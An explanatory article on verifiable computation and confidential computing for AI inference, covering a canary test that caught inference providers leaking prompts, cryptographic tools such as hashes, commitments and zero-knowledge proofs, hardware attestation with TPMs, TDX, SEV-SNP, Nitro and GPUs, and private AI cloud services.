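# Proving That a Computation Was Run Correctly: Trusted Hardware, Cryptographic Proofs and Their Use for AI

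## What does it mean to prove that a program ran correctly?

Verifiable computation is the study of how to check work done on someone else's computer. A person who rents a server, or sends a question to an AI model in a data centre, normally has only the operator's assurance that the machine ran the stated program on the stated data. Researchers look for evidence that could replace that assurance. The prover is the party that runs the computation and supplies the evidence, and the verifier is the party that checks it. The problem is older than cloud computing. In 1991, László Babai, Lance Fortnow, Leonid Levin and Mario Szegedy described a setup in which one reliable PC could monitor "a herd of supercomputers" with untested hardware and unreliable software. Walfish and Blumberg used that passage as the epigraph to their 2015 survey of the field, *Verifying computations without reexecuting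 them*.

### A promise and a test of it

Companies that run trained AI models for customers are called inference providers. Many of them promise zero data retention (ZDR), meaning that they will not store prompts and responses after serving a request. Customers often reach these providers through a gateway such as OpenRouter, which passes requests from a single interface to many providers. OpenRouter's documentation page *Zero Data Retention* defines ZDR as a provider not storing data "for any period of time". A customer can restrict requests to endpoints (providers' access points for individual models) that have a ZDR policy.

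OpenRouter's gateway relied mostly on providers' written commitments, listing retention policies "as reflected in each provider's terms". Vercel, which runs another gateway, routes requests based on providers' commitments to zero data retention, which its documentation describes as "self-reported".

In November 2026 the industrial security company Dragos published a test of such promises. It had planted secrets in about two million prompts to AI services and found three provider breaches, according to *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026). Each prompt carried unique web links and bait credentials, including working keys to empty accounts at AWS, Amazon's cloud service (Constantin, 2026, *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*). Security researchers call such bait a canary. Each secret appeared only in one prompt, so anyone who used it must have got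 it from that prompt.

None of the three providers knew of its breach until Dragos told it, and the earliest breach dated back to mid-July. The largest involved a couple of hundred AWS keys. Dragos had sent each key in only one request, during a few short windows in late October, and the thief took every request from those windows, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026). Some of the stolen keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran, so the thief was probably copying traffic as it arrived. At the other two providers, some of the stolen requests carried the zero data retention (ZDR) flag. Real customers' requests passed through the same machines, and Dragos thinks the attackers almost certainly copied those too.

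Other leaks happened without a break-in. On one marketplace for AI inference, sellers offered the lowest prices, switched on logging and kept what customers sent. The systems of one Chinese AI lab, which Dragos did not name, fetched the links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked ZDR (zero data retention) or "no data collection". On 24 November, MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, attributed similar behaviour to its security monitoring, which it said had extracted links from some forwarded requests, including ZDR ones, and opened some of them automatically. The company found no sign that prompts or responses had otherwise reached third parties, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026).

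On 22 November, OpenRouter announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three providers and withdrawn ZDR status from 125 endpoints, some of them only as a precaution. The findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. It is now adapting the canary method for regular use, and it wants "appropriate assurances and validation" before it restores ZDR status to any endpoint. Its notice links to security announcements from three providers. One is Together AI's *Security event* (2026), which informs customers of an incident involving a subset of prompts from June and July. Another is from Phala, a company that runs software inside the kind of protected hardware that later sections describe.

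Before the test, customers who chose a ZDR endpoint had only the provider's promise. The test gave some of them evidence that somebody had read ZDR-marked prompts. A used key shows that someone read the prompt, but an unused key shows very little, since a thief may be slow or have no interest in AWS accounts. One planted link turned up in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, 24 days after Dragos had sent the prompt, and a large US provider was still crawling another link more than two months after a single request. Unused canaries, however many there are, therefore can't prove that a provider keeps nothing. Evidence that a provider behaved correctly has to come from somewhere else, and it has to begin with an exact statement of what the provider is claiming.

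### The problem stated exactly

In Walfish and Blumberg's setup, a verifier sends a program and an input to a prover, which returns an output. If the output is correct, an honest prover should be able to convince the verifier by answering questions or supplying a certificate. If the output is wrong, the verifier should reject it with high probability.

AI services add one ingredient, which is data that the prover holds and may not want to hand over. The usual example is a model's weights, the numbers that training has set. The claim then takes the form

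y = F(W, x)

where F is the program, W the prover's data, x the verifier's input and y the output. The verifier knows F, x and y. In place of W it holds c, a short value that fixes W so that the prover cannot change it later unnoticed. A protocol for checking the claim should meet three conditions:

- Completeness: if the claim is true and the prover follows the protocol, the verifier accepts.
- Soundness: if the claim is false, the verifier accepts with probability at most ε, whatever the prover does. Designers choose ε, often so small that they can ignore it.
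- Economy: checking costs the verifier less than running F would, or else the verifier could not run F at all, for instance because it does not have W.

The soundness condition covers every possible prover. The designer specifies correct behaviour and makes any departure from it detectable, so nobody has to list the ways of cheating or distinguish fraud from a faulty memory chip. A spam filter, by contrast, relies on known features of spam, so a new kind can get past it.

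Without the economy condition, the problem would be easy. The prover could send W and a record of every intermediate step, and the verifier could check them all, which takes as much work as running the program. The prover, however, can expect to do extra work. Walfish and Blumberg accepted some overhead in exchange for assurance, but in 2015 it was several orders of magnitude, and they called the systems of the day "basically toys".

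A chatbot usually picks each word partly at random, so F(W, x) has a definite value only if x includes the random numbers. The input x must also include any hidden instructions that the operator puts before the user's text. Dragos found a marketplace seller who quietly adds about 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads) to every prompt. Such a seller may run exactly the advertised model and still return F(W, x′), where x′ is the altered input, to a customer who asked for F(W, x).

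### Four things a user may want

A user who asks for proof that a program "ran correctly" may mean any of four guarantees: that the machine ran the right program, that the result is right, that the data stayed secret, or that the program itself behaves well. People often confuse these, but evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

Running the right program does not guarantee the right result, because a hardware fault or corrupted storage can make a machine return a wrong answer even when it has loaded exactly the intended software. A correct result also doesn't prove that the intended program ran. For example, a server can return 144 for 12 × 12 by looking it up in a table instead of running the multiplication program. This hardly matters for a single multiplication, but it matters a good deal to someone who wants to know which model a company is using, because a smaller and cheaper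 model will often produce the same answer to an easy question.

Secrecy is separate from both. At the provider with the largest breach, the theft seems to have happened where requests entered the system, before they reached the models. Every model may have been the advertised one, and every answer may have been computed correctly, while a stranger copied the questions. Whether y = F(W, x) holds does not depend on what else the machine did with x, so the equation cannot rule out such a theft. Secrecy can also survive when correctness does not, since a machine that nobody can look into can still return nonsense.

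A proof that a program ran correctly does not guarantee that the program behaves well, although this is the guarantee people most often assume without noticing. Suppose a user has conclusive evidence that a server ran program F and nothing else. If F contains a line that writes every prompt to a log file, the server will do so and the evidence will still be valid. According to MiniMax, its link-opening monitor was doing what its designers had built it to do. Similarly, a proof that a model's weights produced a piece of medical advice does not show whether the advice is good. To find out whether F should be run, somebody has to read or test it, and then confirm that the version they checked is the exact version in use.

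### The basic tools

A hash function can tie a judgement to an exact version. It turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash or digest. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 64 hexadecimal characters, which begin 2cf24dba for the word "hello" and 185f8db3 for "Hello". Anyone can compute a hash quickly, but no one has published two different inputs with the same SHA-256 output. If the hash of a downloaded file matches the one its developer posted, the user can treat the file as identical to the developer's, even if it is hundreds of gigabytes in size.

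A commitment fixes a value without revealing it. Suppose Alice and Bob want to toss a coin over the telephone. Alice chooses heads, adds a long random number, and sends Bob the hash of the two together. Bob makes his call. Alice then reveals the word and the number, and Bob recomputes the hash to check them. Alice cannot switch to tails, because she would need a second input with the same hash. This property is called binding. Bob also cannot learn her choice before she reveals it, a property called hiding. Hiding depends on the random number, since without it Bob could hash "heads" and "tails" and compare the results with the hash Alice sent. The value c in the formal statement is a commitment to W. It stops a company from swapping models between proofs, but it does not ensure that the model the company committed to was a good one.

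A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, lets a prover open one part of what it has committed to with only a short proof. With eight records, the prover hashes each one, then hashes the results in pairs to get four hashes, then two, then one. This last hash, called the root, is the commitment. To show that record 3 belongs to the set, the prover sends the record with three hashes: the hash of record 4, the combined hash of records 1 and 2, and the combined hash of records 5 to 8. The verifier hashes record 3, combines the result with these hashes in order, and checks that the final hash matches the root. Doubling the number of records adds only one hash to the proof, so a proof for a billion records needs about 30 hashes, which take up less than a kilobyte.

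Hashes can show whether data has changed, and digital signatures can also show who vouches for it. A software company, for example, keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. It signs an update with the private key, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. The check fails if even one character of the update has changed. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed those exact bytes. It does not show that the update is harmless or that the company signed it, since a thief who copied the key could also sign updates.

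The checker also needs to know whose public key it has. Browsers solve this with a certificate chain. When a customer opens a bank's website, the site sends a certificate, which is a signed statement that a public key belongs to that site. An intermediate authority signs this certificate, and a root authority signs another one vouching for the intermediate's key. The root's key comes with the browser or operating system. If either authority is careless about what it signs, the browser may accept a key that doesn't belong to the bank.

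Randomness can give a verifier soundness with less work than the prover does, as in a check that the Latvian mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds published in the 1970s. Suppose a prover claims that the product of two 128 × 128 tables of numbers, A and B, is C. Computing the product by the schoolbook method takes about 2.1 million multiplications. The verifier instead picks a random column r of zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr, which takes at most about 49,000 multiplications. The two always agree if C is right, and they agree at most half the time if C is wrong anywhere. Twenty independent rounds bring the chance of accepting a false product below one in a million. The prover must not know r in advance, or it could prepare a wrong C that passes.

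Proof systems for committed data aim for a stronger property than soundness, called knowledge soundness, which means that a prover who can convince the verifier must actually have data that match the commitment c. A hash function maps an unlimited supply of inputs to a limited set of outputs, so other data that match c almost certainly exist, though no one can find them. A proof that only shows that there exist matching data that lead to y could therefore be sound but worthless.

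A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing beyond the truth of the claim. In a standard illustration, a colour-blind verifier holds a red ball and a green ball that look identical to him, and the prover claims that they differ in colour. He puts them behind his back, chooses whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether he did. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and her chance of answering correctly twenty times in a row would be about one in a million. Her correct answers convince him that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red. The formal definition requires that the verifier could have produced a convincing imitation of the whole exchange without the prover.

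The zero-knowledge property protects the prover's secrets from the verifier, but it does not hide the verifier's input x from the prover, who needs it to compute y. A provider could attach a zero-knowledge proof to every answer, keep its weights confidential and convince every customer that the result was right, but an attacker could still steal prompts as they reached the provider.

### Where the trust comes from

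Every method of checking a remote computation relies on something the verifier already trusts, and the three main candidates are a chip maker, mathematics and an honest second party. A chip maker's processors can run software inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter, and can sign a statement of what they loaded. The mathematical method is a SNARK, a short proof that the output follows from the program and the data. A second party can repeat all or part of the work. Walfish and Blumberg point out the assumptions behind the alternatives to proofs. Trusted hardware needs a chain of trust and a chip that works as its maker intended. Repeating the work on several machines helps only if they do not fail together, and cloud machines are often alike. Checking a small sample of answers will catch a provider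 who is often wrong, but will probably miss one who cheats once. Proofs need few assumptions about how the prover might fail, but have historically taken by far the most computation to produce. A TEE is also meant to keep the operator from seeing the data, whereas a proof does not hide the prompt from the operator, and a second party who re-runs the whole request normally has to read it too.

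## How can a chip show a distant user what software it is running?

To give evidence about the software on a machine, a chip must record each program before that program starts and sign the record with a key that no program can read. The software must not be able to interfere with either step. The record, called a measurement, is a cryptographic hash of the software and its settings. In remote attestation, the hardware signs a measurement so that a distant party can check what was loaded. PCs have contained chips for this since the early 2000s, but the early ones did not stop owners from reading the data on their machines.

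### Measured boot

The Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a small security chip that manufacturers have built into PCs and servers since about 2003. It holds a set of registers that start at zero when the machine powers up. Software cannot write a value of its choice into them. It can only extend a register, by a rule that appears in TianoCore's *TCG Trusted Boot Chain in EDK II*, a guide to open-source PC firmware:

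new register = H(old register || H(component))

H is a hash function, and the two bars mean that the values stand end to end. In a measured boot, each piece of software hashes the next piece, extends a register with the result and only then starts it. Suppose a machine loads firmware A, boot loader B and operating system kernel C, all into one register:

r₁ = H(0 || H(A))
r₂ = H(r₁ || H(B))
r₃ = H(r₂ || H(C))

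Anyone who has A, B and C can compute r₃, and r₃ fixes both their content and their order. Suppose that another sequence, A′, B′, C′, also ended in r₃. Then r₂ || H(C) and r₂′ || H(C′) would have the same hash. Nobody can find two different inputs with the same hash, so the two must be identical, which means that C′ = C and r₂′ = r₂. The same argument applied to r₂ gives B′ = B, and then A′ = A. A longer or shorter list fails too, because one of the hashes would have to equal the starting value, which is all zeros.

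A malicious kernel cannot hide that it was loaded either, because the boot loader puts the kernel's hash into the register before the kernel runs. To restore the expected value, the kernel would need to find an input that changes the register's current value to the expected one, and a good hash function makes this infeasible.

A single final value is hard to interpret, so the firmware also keeps a log of what it measured. strongSwan's *PCR Boot Events* shows one such log from an Ubuntu machine, with 136 extensions during a single start. A verifier replays the log and compares the result with the register values that the TPM signed. The log needs no protection, because an edited log would not produce the signed values.

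No earlier software measures the first piece of firmware, so the verifier has to trust it outright. A TPM also doesn't reduce the trusted computing base, all the hardware and software that must behave correctly for a guarantee to hold. On a rented server this includes the hypervisor, the program that runs several customers' virtual machines on one computer and can normally read all their memory. The customer still has to trust the hypervisor, even though the TPM can identify it.

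### Shrinking the trusted part

In 2015 Intel introduced Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which greatly reduced the trusted computing base. A developer puts the sensitive part of an application into an enclave, a region of memory that only the code inside it can read. Users no longer have to trust the host's operating system, the hypervisor or attached devices, as Cheng, Ozga and colleagues explain in *Intel TDX Demystified* (2023). They have to trust only the enclave's own code, the processor with its microcode, and a few enclaves that Intel supplies. But developers had to split their programs in two. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026), in *ENCLAVEX*, attribute SGX's limited adoption to difficult development, poor software compatibility and slow performance.

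A confidential virtual machine protects more software, including a whole operating system, so that existing programs can run in it unchanged. AMD began in 2017 with Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV), which encrypted memory. The second generation also protected the processor's registers. The third, SEV-SNP, has shipped since early 2021 and adds protection against tampering with memory. Intel's counterpart is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX).

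Both designs remove the hypervisor, the host's operating system and the cloud company's staff from the trusted computing base. But they add back the customer's operating system, and a flaw anywhere in it can expose the data. TDX also depends on the TDX Module, software signed by Intel that manages protected machines in place of the hypervisor. It depends on SGX too, because an SGX enclave signs TDX's attestations.

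An AWS Nitro Enclave is a small isolated virtual machine that runs beside a customer's ordinary server. It shuts out that server's administrators and anyone who has broken into the server. The Nitro Hypervisor produces the signed attestation document, according to AWS's *Cryptographic attestation*, so AWS itself stays in the trusted computing base. That may suit a bank that worries about thieves in its own systems, but a customer who wants protection from AWS gets little assurance beyond AWS's own word.

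### Keeping the hypervisor out

Confidential virtual machines combine encryption, which guards against someone who reads the memory chips, with access control, which guards against other software on the same computer. In TDX, data are unencrypted inside the processor package. The memory controller encrypts each 64-byte line when it goes out to main memory and decrypts it when it returns. Each virtual machine has its own random key, which the processor generates and never reveals to software. The hypervisor assigns each key an ID number.

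If the hypervisor reads a protected line, the processor returns zeros instead of the encrypted data, because an observer could learn something from seeing when that data changes. The hypervisor can still overwrite protected memory, but TDX detects this using an extra bit attached to each line. The memory controller sets the bit to 1 when the protected machine writes to the line and to 0 when anything else does. If the protected machine later reads a line whose bit is 0, the TDX Module shuts the machine down permanently. Cheng and colleagues point out that someone with direct access to the memory chips could also set this bit. TDX therefore has an optional mode that stores a 28-bit authentication code with each line. A random change would match the code about once in 268 million attempts.

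Under SEV-SNP, the hypervisor still translates a virtual machine's addresses into physical ones, but the processor checks the result. *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud* describes the table the processor uses for this check. The table has a 16-byte entry for every 4-kilobyte page of memory, so it takes up about 4 gigabytes on a server with a terabyte of memory. Each entry records which virtual machine owns the page and the address that machine uses for it. The address matters because a hypervisor that could neither read nor change two pages might still do damage by swapping them.

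The hypervisor still decides when a virtual machine runs and how much memory it gets, so it can always stop the machine. According to AMD's own list in Singh's *SEV SNP*, SEV-SNP also does not prevent attacks on the voltage supply and data buses of a running computer, or some side channels, which are ways to infer secrets from signs such as timing or patterns of memory access. Network cards and disks are outside the protected area, so a virtual machine must encrypt any secret data before passing it to them through shared, unprotected memory.

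### One attestation, step by step

Suppose a hospital wants to send patient notes to a program in a TDX virtual machine, which runs at a company that the hospital has no particular reason to trust. The exchange could go as follows:

1. The hospital's computer picks a long random number, called a nonce, and sends it to the virtual machine. A recording of an old attestation will not contain this number, so the company cannot replay one from before it changed the software. This gives the attestation freshness.
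2. Software in the virtual machine generates a new pair of keys, one public and one private. It hashes the public key together with the nonce.
3. The virtual machine passes this hash to the TDX Module, which reserves a 64-byte field for such data. The processor produces a report that contains the field, the virtual machine's measurements, and the measurement and version of the TDX Module. It protects the report with an authentication code that only the same processor can check.
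4. An enclave written by Intel, called the Quoting Enclave, checks the code and replaces it with a digital signature, which anyone can check. The signed report is called a quote.
5. The hospital verifies the signature and the certificates behind it. A key specific to that computer vouches for the Quoting Enclave's key, and Intel vouches for the computer's key. The hospital also checks that Intel has revoked none of these keys and that the computer's firmware is up to date.
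6. The hospital compares the measurements with the values it expects.
7. It hashes the public key and the nonce for itself and checks that the result matches the 64-byte field.
8. Only now does it encrypt the notes so that the holder of the private key can read them, and send them.

Without step 7, the company could run a program that copies everything on an ordinary server and forward the hospital's nonce to a genuine confidential virtual machine elsewhere. The genuine quote would pass every other check, and the hospital would send its notes to the ordinary server. Cheng and colleagues call this a relay attack. Binding the key to the quote prevents it because the ordinary server cannot decrypt the notes without the private key. This protection depends on step 6, since a badly written or dishonest program could generate the key inside the protected machine and then reveal it.

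The measurements in step 6 come from five registers, all of which follow the extend rule:

| TDX register | What it records |
|---|---|
| MRTD | The virtual machine's initial firmware |
| RTMR0 | Firmware data and settings |
| RTMR1 | Operating system kernel, initial file system and boot parameters |
| RTMR2 | Applications |
| RTMR3 | Reserved |

The untrusted hypervisor loads the initial firmware, but it cannot misreport what it loaded. For every page it adds, the TDX Module extends MRTD with the page's address. The hypervisor then has the module measure the page's contents in blocks of 256 bytes. If the hypervisor skips a block, alters a byte or puts a page at a different address, MRTD ends up with a different value. The hypervisor closes MRTD before the virtual machine starts, and the software inside fills the other four registers as it loads.

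AMD's version uses a separate microcontroller on the chip, instead of a signing enclave, to sign the report. The signing key depends on the individual chip and the firmware version, so firmware with a known flaw cannot produce a signature that passes for one from the repaired version. AMD issues the certificate for the key.

AWS has built the last steps into its key management service, which checks a Nitro enclave's attestation document and compares the measurements in it with the customer's policy. The service then encrypts its reply with the public key in the document, as AWS's *How Amazon Nitro Enclaves uses Amazon KMS* explains. The customer's ordinary server passes the reply to the enclave but cannot read it.

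Attestation can also protect a disk from the person who owns it. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel® TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (Patidar, Bindra and colleagues, 2026) describes a service by Manifold Labs that runs customers' work on computers owned by strangers. The company encrypts each virtual machine's disk with a separate key and stores the key with the measurement that the machine should produce, which it calculates in advance. When the owner starts the machine, a small program requests a quote before the operating system has fully loaded. The key service releases the disk key only if the measurement matches, so the disk stays locked if the owner has altered the kernel. The check repeats about every 72 minutes with a new nonce, to confirm that the machine is still in an attested state.

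### Bringing in the GPU

Large AI models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), which must hold the model and the prompts unencrypted while they compute. NVIDIA introduced a confidential mode with its Hopper-generation H100 GPU. The mode requires a confidential virtual machine on the CPU and extends that machine's protection to the GPU. NVIDIA has published little about the design, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed much of it in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* by intercepting traffic between the system's parts.

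When the GPU starts, it checks NVIDIA's signatures on its firmware. The driver in the virtual machine and the GPU then agree on a shared secret, from which they derive separate keys for different channels and directions. Neither side can read the other's protected memory directly, so the sender encrypts the data and places it in a shared buffer, and the receiver copies it out and decrypts it. Counters advance with every message, so the receiver rejects replayed copies.

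A firewall also blocks the host's access to protected GPU memory and to most of the GPU's control registers. Gu and colleagues tested it with about 4.2 million reads across the register space. About 8 per cent of the reads returned a value in normal mode, but only 1,042 (0.02 per cent) did in confidential mode. NVIDIA has not documented what all of the registers that are still readable do.

The GPU has its own attestation. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into each chip. At startup, the GPU combines this key with measurements of its firmware to derive a signing key, so different firmware produces a different key. The virtual machine sends the GPU a nonce and receives a signed report with 64 measurement records. It checks a chain of five certificates that ends at NVIDIA's root, then compares the records with reference values that NVIDIA has signed.

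This exchange takes place between the virtual machine and the GPU, so a distant user needs a way to learn the outcome. The virtual machine's software can refuse to work with a GPU that fails the check. The CPU's measurement covers that software, so a user who has examined the software can rely on the CPU quote alone. Manifold Labs instead puts the GPU's report into the free field of the CPU quote, so one signature covers both.

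Many models are too large for one GPU, and the links between GPUs then need protection too. NVIDIA left its fast link, NVLink, unencrypted on Hopper GPUs for the sake of speed, so someone who tapped it could read or change the traffic. The next generation, Blackwell, encrypts it. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran models on eight Blackwell GPUs with NVLink, the link to the CPU and the command channel all encrypted. Encryption slowed the models by an amount that depended heavily on the software's settings. The memory of the H100, a Hopper GPU, is not encrypted either, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025). It sits inside the chip package, where probing it would be difficult and could easily destroy the chip, and NVIDIA's threat model excludes such attacks.

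The GPU is probably the hardest part of the system for outsiders to assess. Gu and colleagues found that the H100 encrypts the content of control commands but leaves most of the accompanying bookkeeping data readable. A hostile host can follow the commands' progress and might be able to repeat, drop or reorder them. The researchers reported their findings to NVIDIA. They could not assess the path that carries users' own data and programs because the software that handles it is closed-source.

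### From a hash to source code

In step 6, the hospital needs an expected value to compare with the measurement. A TDX measurement is a string of 96 hexadecimal digits, and the hospital can't tell from it how the program behaves. If the hospital gets the expected value from the company, a match confirms only that the company is running the program it chose to run. Somebody has to read the program's source code and show that it produces this measurement.

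Showing this is hard because compiling the same source code twice often gives two different files. The tools may insert the date or the name of the folder they ran in, or pack files in the order the disk returns them, and any such difference changes the hash. Developers can prevent this with a reproducible build. They fix the exact versions of the compiler and libraries, set all dates to a constant and sort the files, so that anyone compiling the same source gets an identical file.

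A reviewer can then read the code, build it and calculate the measurement independently. AWS's build tool for Nitro enclaves prints the measurements of the image, the kernel and the application when it finishes. Most users will never do this, but they benefit if a reviewer who gets a different value says so publicly. Reproducible builds shift some trust to the compiler, since everyone who uses the same tampered compiler will get the same tampered program.

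A reviewer cannot check every layer. Intel publishes the TDX Module's source code, but Cheng and colleagues note that customers have to trust that the version Intel signed matches it. Most of NVIDIA's GPU firmware is closed, so a verifier can compare its measurements only with NVIDIA's reference values. In the virtual TPM that AWS offers for its ordinary servers, the two registers that normally cover the earliest boot code hold constant values. According to AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents*, this lets the company update that code safely, but it also prevents customers from seeing in the measurements that the code has changed.

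Frequent updates cause another problem, since each new version has a new measurement. The user can instead check who signed the software. Nitro enclaves have a register for this, which holds a measurement of the signing certificate and stays the same from one version to the next. This saves work, but the user then has to trust every version the keyholder ever signs, including one made to attack a single user.

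A public transparency log makes such a special version hard to hide. The company adds the measurement of every release to a public list that it can extend but not edit, ideally together with the source code. Each user's software then refuses to send data to a server whose measurement is not on the list. The company can still release a harmful version, but it has to leave a permanent public record that reviewers can find. Browser makers already use logs of this kind to catch website certificates that an authority should not have issued.

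The log is a Merkle tree, so one short proof can show that a given measurement is in it, and another can show that nobody has rewritten the older entries. Suppose a log with four entries has the root R, and the operator adds four more. The new root is the hash H(R || S), where S is the combined hash of entries 5 to 8. The operator sends S to anyone who has kept R, and that person recomputes the new root to check it. An operator who had altered entry 2 could not pass this check. The same method works for logs of other sizes but needs a few more hashes.

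A dishonest operator could still keep two logs, one for the victim and one for everybody else, each consistent with its own past. To prevent this, users need to compare the roots they receive or rely on independent witnesses who sign each root after checking that it extends the last one they saw. Logging a release also doesn't involve examining the software, so a harmful release can go unnoticed if no reviewer reads the entries.

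### What the signature covers

A valid TDX quote directly shows only that a processor with an Intel-certified key loaded software with the hashes given in the quote, on the given firmware version, and that this software then supplied the quote's 64-byte value. If that value depends on the nonce, the quote must also be newer than the nonce.

The measurement describes what the machine loaded, so it does not change if an attacker later exploits a bug in the running program. To address part of this problem, *EXIA*, by Huang, Kao and colleagues, proposes also measuring every input that enters the protected program, in order. The user calculates the expected measurement and compares it with the one the chip reports. This can reveal an input that a hostile host has added, but only if the user knows all the legitimate inputs, as with a public training dataset or a service with a single user.

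A quote also does not show who can access the machine. Many companies manage their servers with Kubernetes, a system that starts and supervises programs across many computers. Schambach and colleagues point out that a Kubernetes administrator can normally open a command line inside a confidential virtual machine and read sensitive data there, even though the machine has passed attestation. They therefore measure the application separately and give decryption keys only to it.

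Files that the software loads later may also fall outside the measurement. For an AI service, the most important of these are usually the model's weights, which can be hundreds of gigabytes on a separate disk. A quote identifies the model only if the measured software checks the weights against a fixed hash or records their hash in one of the registers. Otherwise, the company could swap in a cheaper model without changing any measurement.

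Finally, a standard quote does not show where the computer is or who has physical control of it. A genuine processor in a stranger's basement produces the same kind of signature as one in a guarded data centre, but its owner has far more opportunity to tamper with the hardware. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes adding evidence about the data centre to Intel's checks. Manifold Labs more crudely ties each virtual machine to the internet address from which it first passed attestation. This makes it harder for an owner to copy the machine and start it elsewhere, but an owner whose address changes for an innocent reason permanently loses access to the machine.

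## Which AI services already run on attested hardware, and at what cost?

Apple, Google and Meta run AI services on attested hardware, and people use them from ordinary phones, according to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*. Several small companies sell access to open models in a similar way, and OpenAI began testing its own version in November 2026. These services use protected hardware because their models need to work on unencrypted data. Methods for computing on encrypted data are still too slow for large language models, according to *OpenPcc* (2026), which presents a confidential serving system for widely available hardware.

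### Assistants on phones

Apple launched Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too demanding for an iPhone. Its servers use Apple's own chips and a cut-down version of the phone's operating system. Before sending anything, the phone collects attestations from a group of servers and compares their measurements with a public transparency log. It then encrypts the request so that only servers that pass can read it. Apple designed the servers to keep nothing after they reply, and it left out the remote login tools that administrators normally use.

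An outside company relays the requests, which hides the phone's internet address from Apple. To show that it may use the service, the phone sends a single-use token that does not identify its owner. Both measures also make targeted attacks harder, because an operator who can't tell whose request is arriving can't easily steer one person's requests to a compromised server.

Apple publishes the source code of some components and the software image of each production release, which researchers can inspect and run on a Mac. But Apple also makes the chips, certifies the servers' keys and runs the log. A user who distrusts Apple can rely on what researchers find in the software, but no second company vouches for the hardware.

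Meta's Private Processing divides trust among more companies. WhatsApp uses it for features such as summarizing unread messages on Meta's servers without Meta being able to read them. The servers combine AMD processors with NVIDIA GPUs, and an outside company relays the requests. The app checks the server's measurement against a third party's ledger, and Meta promised in 2025 to let researchers examine the software images. Users still have to trust AMD and NVIDIA, and they have to trust Meta to secure its buildings. They also rely on the relay company not to tell Meta who sent each request.

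Google's Private AI Compute, announced in November 2025, runs on the company's own AI chips. A user's phone checks an attestation before it opens an encrypted channel to the servers. *OpenPcc* reports that the software is closed-source and that Google offers no binary for outsiders to inspect. A valid attestation therefore shows the user only that the server runs software Google has approved.

All three services give weaker protection than end-to-end encrypted messaging, where only the people in the conversation hold the keys. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* lists hardware makers, network operators and abuse monitoring among what users still have to trust. Such systems might still prevent the forced disclosure of chats, since a company that keeps no readable chats would have none to hand over. The paper's example is the New York Times's copyright lawsuit, which compelled OpenAI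 to produce 20 million user chats.

### Hiding the prompt and hiding the model

The phone services exist mainly to hide users' data from the operator. The same hardware can also hide a model's weights from whoever holds the machine, which matters to a developer who wants to run a valuable model in someone else's data centre. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the AI security company Pattern Labs and the Claude developer Anthropic, sets out a reference design for both aims. The parties are the model's owner, the user, and the service provider that supplies the computers.

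Suppose a law firm wants to send a contract to a model whose developer runs it on a rented server. The developer has encrypted the model's weights and stored them in ordinary cloud storage. A program on the server starts a secure enclave, which can communicate only through a tunnel to that server. The enclave copies in the encrypted weights and sends an attestation document to a key management service. If the service accepts the document, it returns the decryption key in a form that only the enclave can read, so the enclave can decrypt the weights but the rest of the server can't.

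The law firm's software then checks the enclave's attestation and encrypts the contract so that only the enclave can read it. The server passes the encrypted contract through the tunnel, and the enclave decrypts it. In the version that uses protected areas on both the CPU and the GPU, the enclave encrypts the contract again for the GPU, which decrypts it and runs the model. The answer returns by the same route, encrypted at each stage.

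The two companies also describe a simpler arrangement that keeps the weights secret but not the prompts. The provider decrypts the firm's contract before forwarding it to the enclave, so the provider can read every prompt. Customers of a "confidential inference" service therefore need to ask whether it protects their prompts, the weights or both.

Where the key service runs affects who could steal the model. A cloud company's own key service is convenient, but an attacker who took over the developer's administrator account could change the service's access policy and decrypt the weights. The developer can instead run the key service inside the enclave, so that the key never leaves it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that the research organisation RAND effectively requires this for the two highest of its five security levels, which cover models that well-resourced states might try to steal.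 The developer of such a model may choose to give up even its own direct access to the weights.

The enclave program handles both sets of secrets, so whoever builds it could add code that leaks either one. To guard against this, the design lets the parties audit the source code and check that a reproducible build of it matches the published file. If only the developer and the provider can see the code, the user still has to trust them. The program can be public even when the model is secret, because it is a general-purpose loader with no secrets of its own.

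Pattern Labs and Anthropic published a design and not a product, and *OpenPcc* notes that it came with no implementation that others could deploy.

### Smaller providers

Phala, NEAR AI and Venice sell what they call private inference, mostly with open models. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes the setup they share. The customer's software can check the attestation before encrypting a prompt. A proxy inside the protected machine then decrypts the prompt and passes it to the program that runs the model. The providers publish source code and fingerprints of the finished software, and public logs record the attestations, so an auditor can later check what ran on a particular day.

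Outsiders can therefore inspect much more than they can at Google. But customers still have to trust Intel, NVIDIA and much open-source software inside the protected machine, and both Phala and NEAR AI have reported attacks. The two companies build on the same software, dstack, so a flaw in it could affect both. Venice sometimes acts as a reseller, passing prompts to another provider's machines under encryption meant to keep Venice from reading them. But according to Miller, the security researcher KTibow found that whoever controls Venice's server could swap in their own key to read the answers, and could also make the model repeat the conversation so far.

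Phala also runs a gateway to other companies' protected models. Phala's *Private Inference* describes two encrypted connections, one from the customer to the gateway and one from the gateway to the machine running the model. A hardware quote authenticates the key at the end of each connection. The customer receives the gateway's attestation and a signed receipt in the same format whether the model runs at Phala, NEAR AI or another provider such as Tinfoil.

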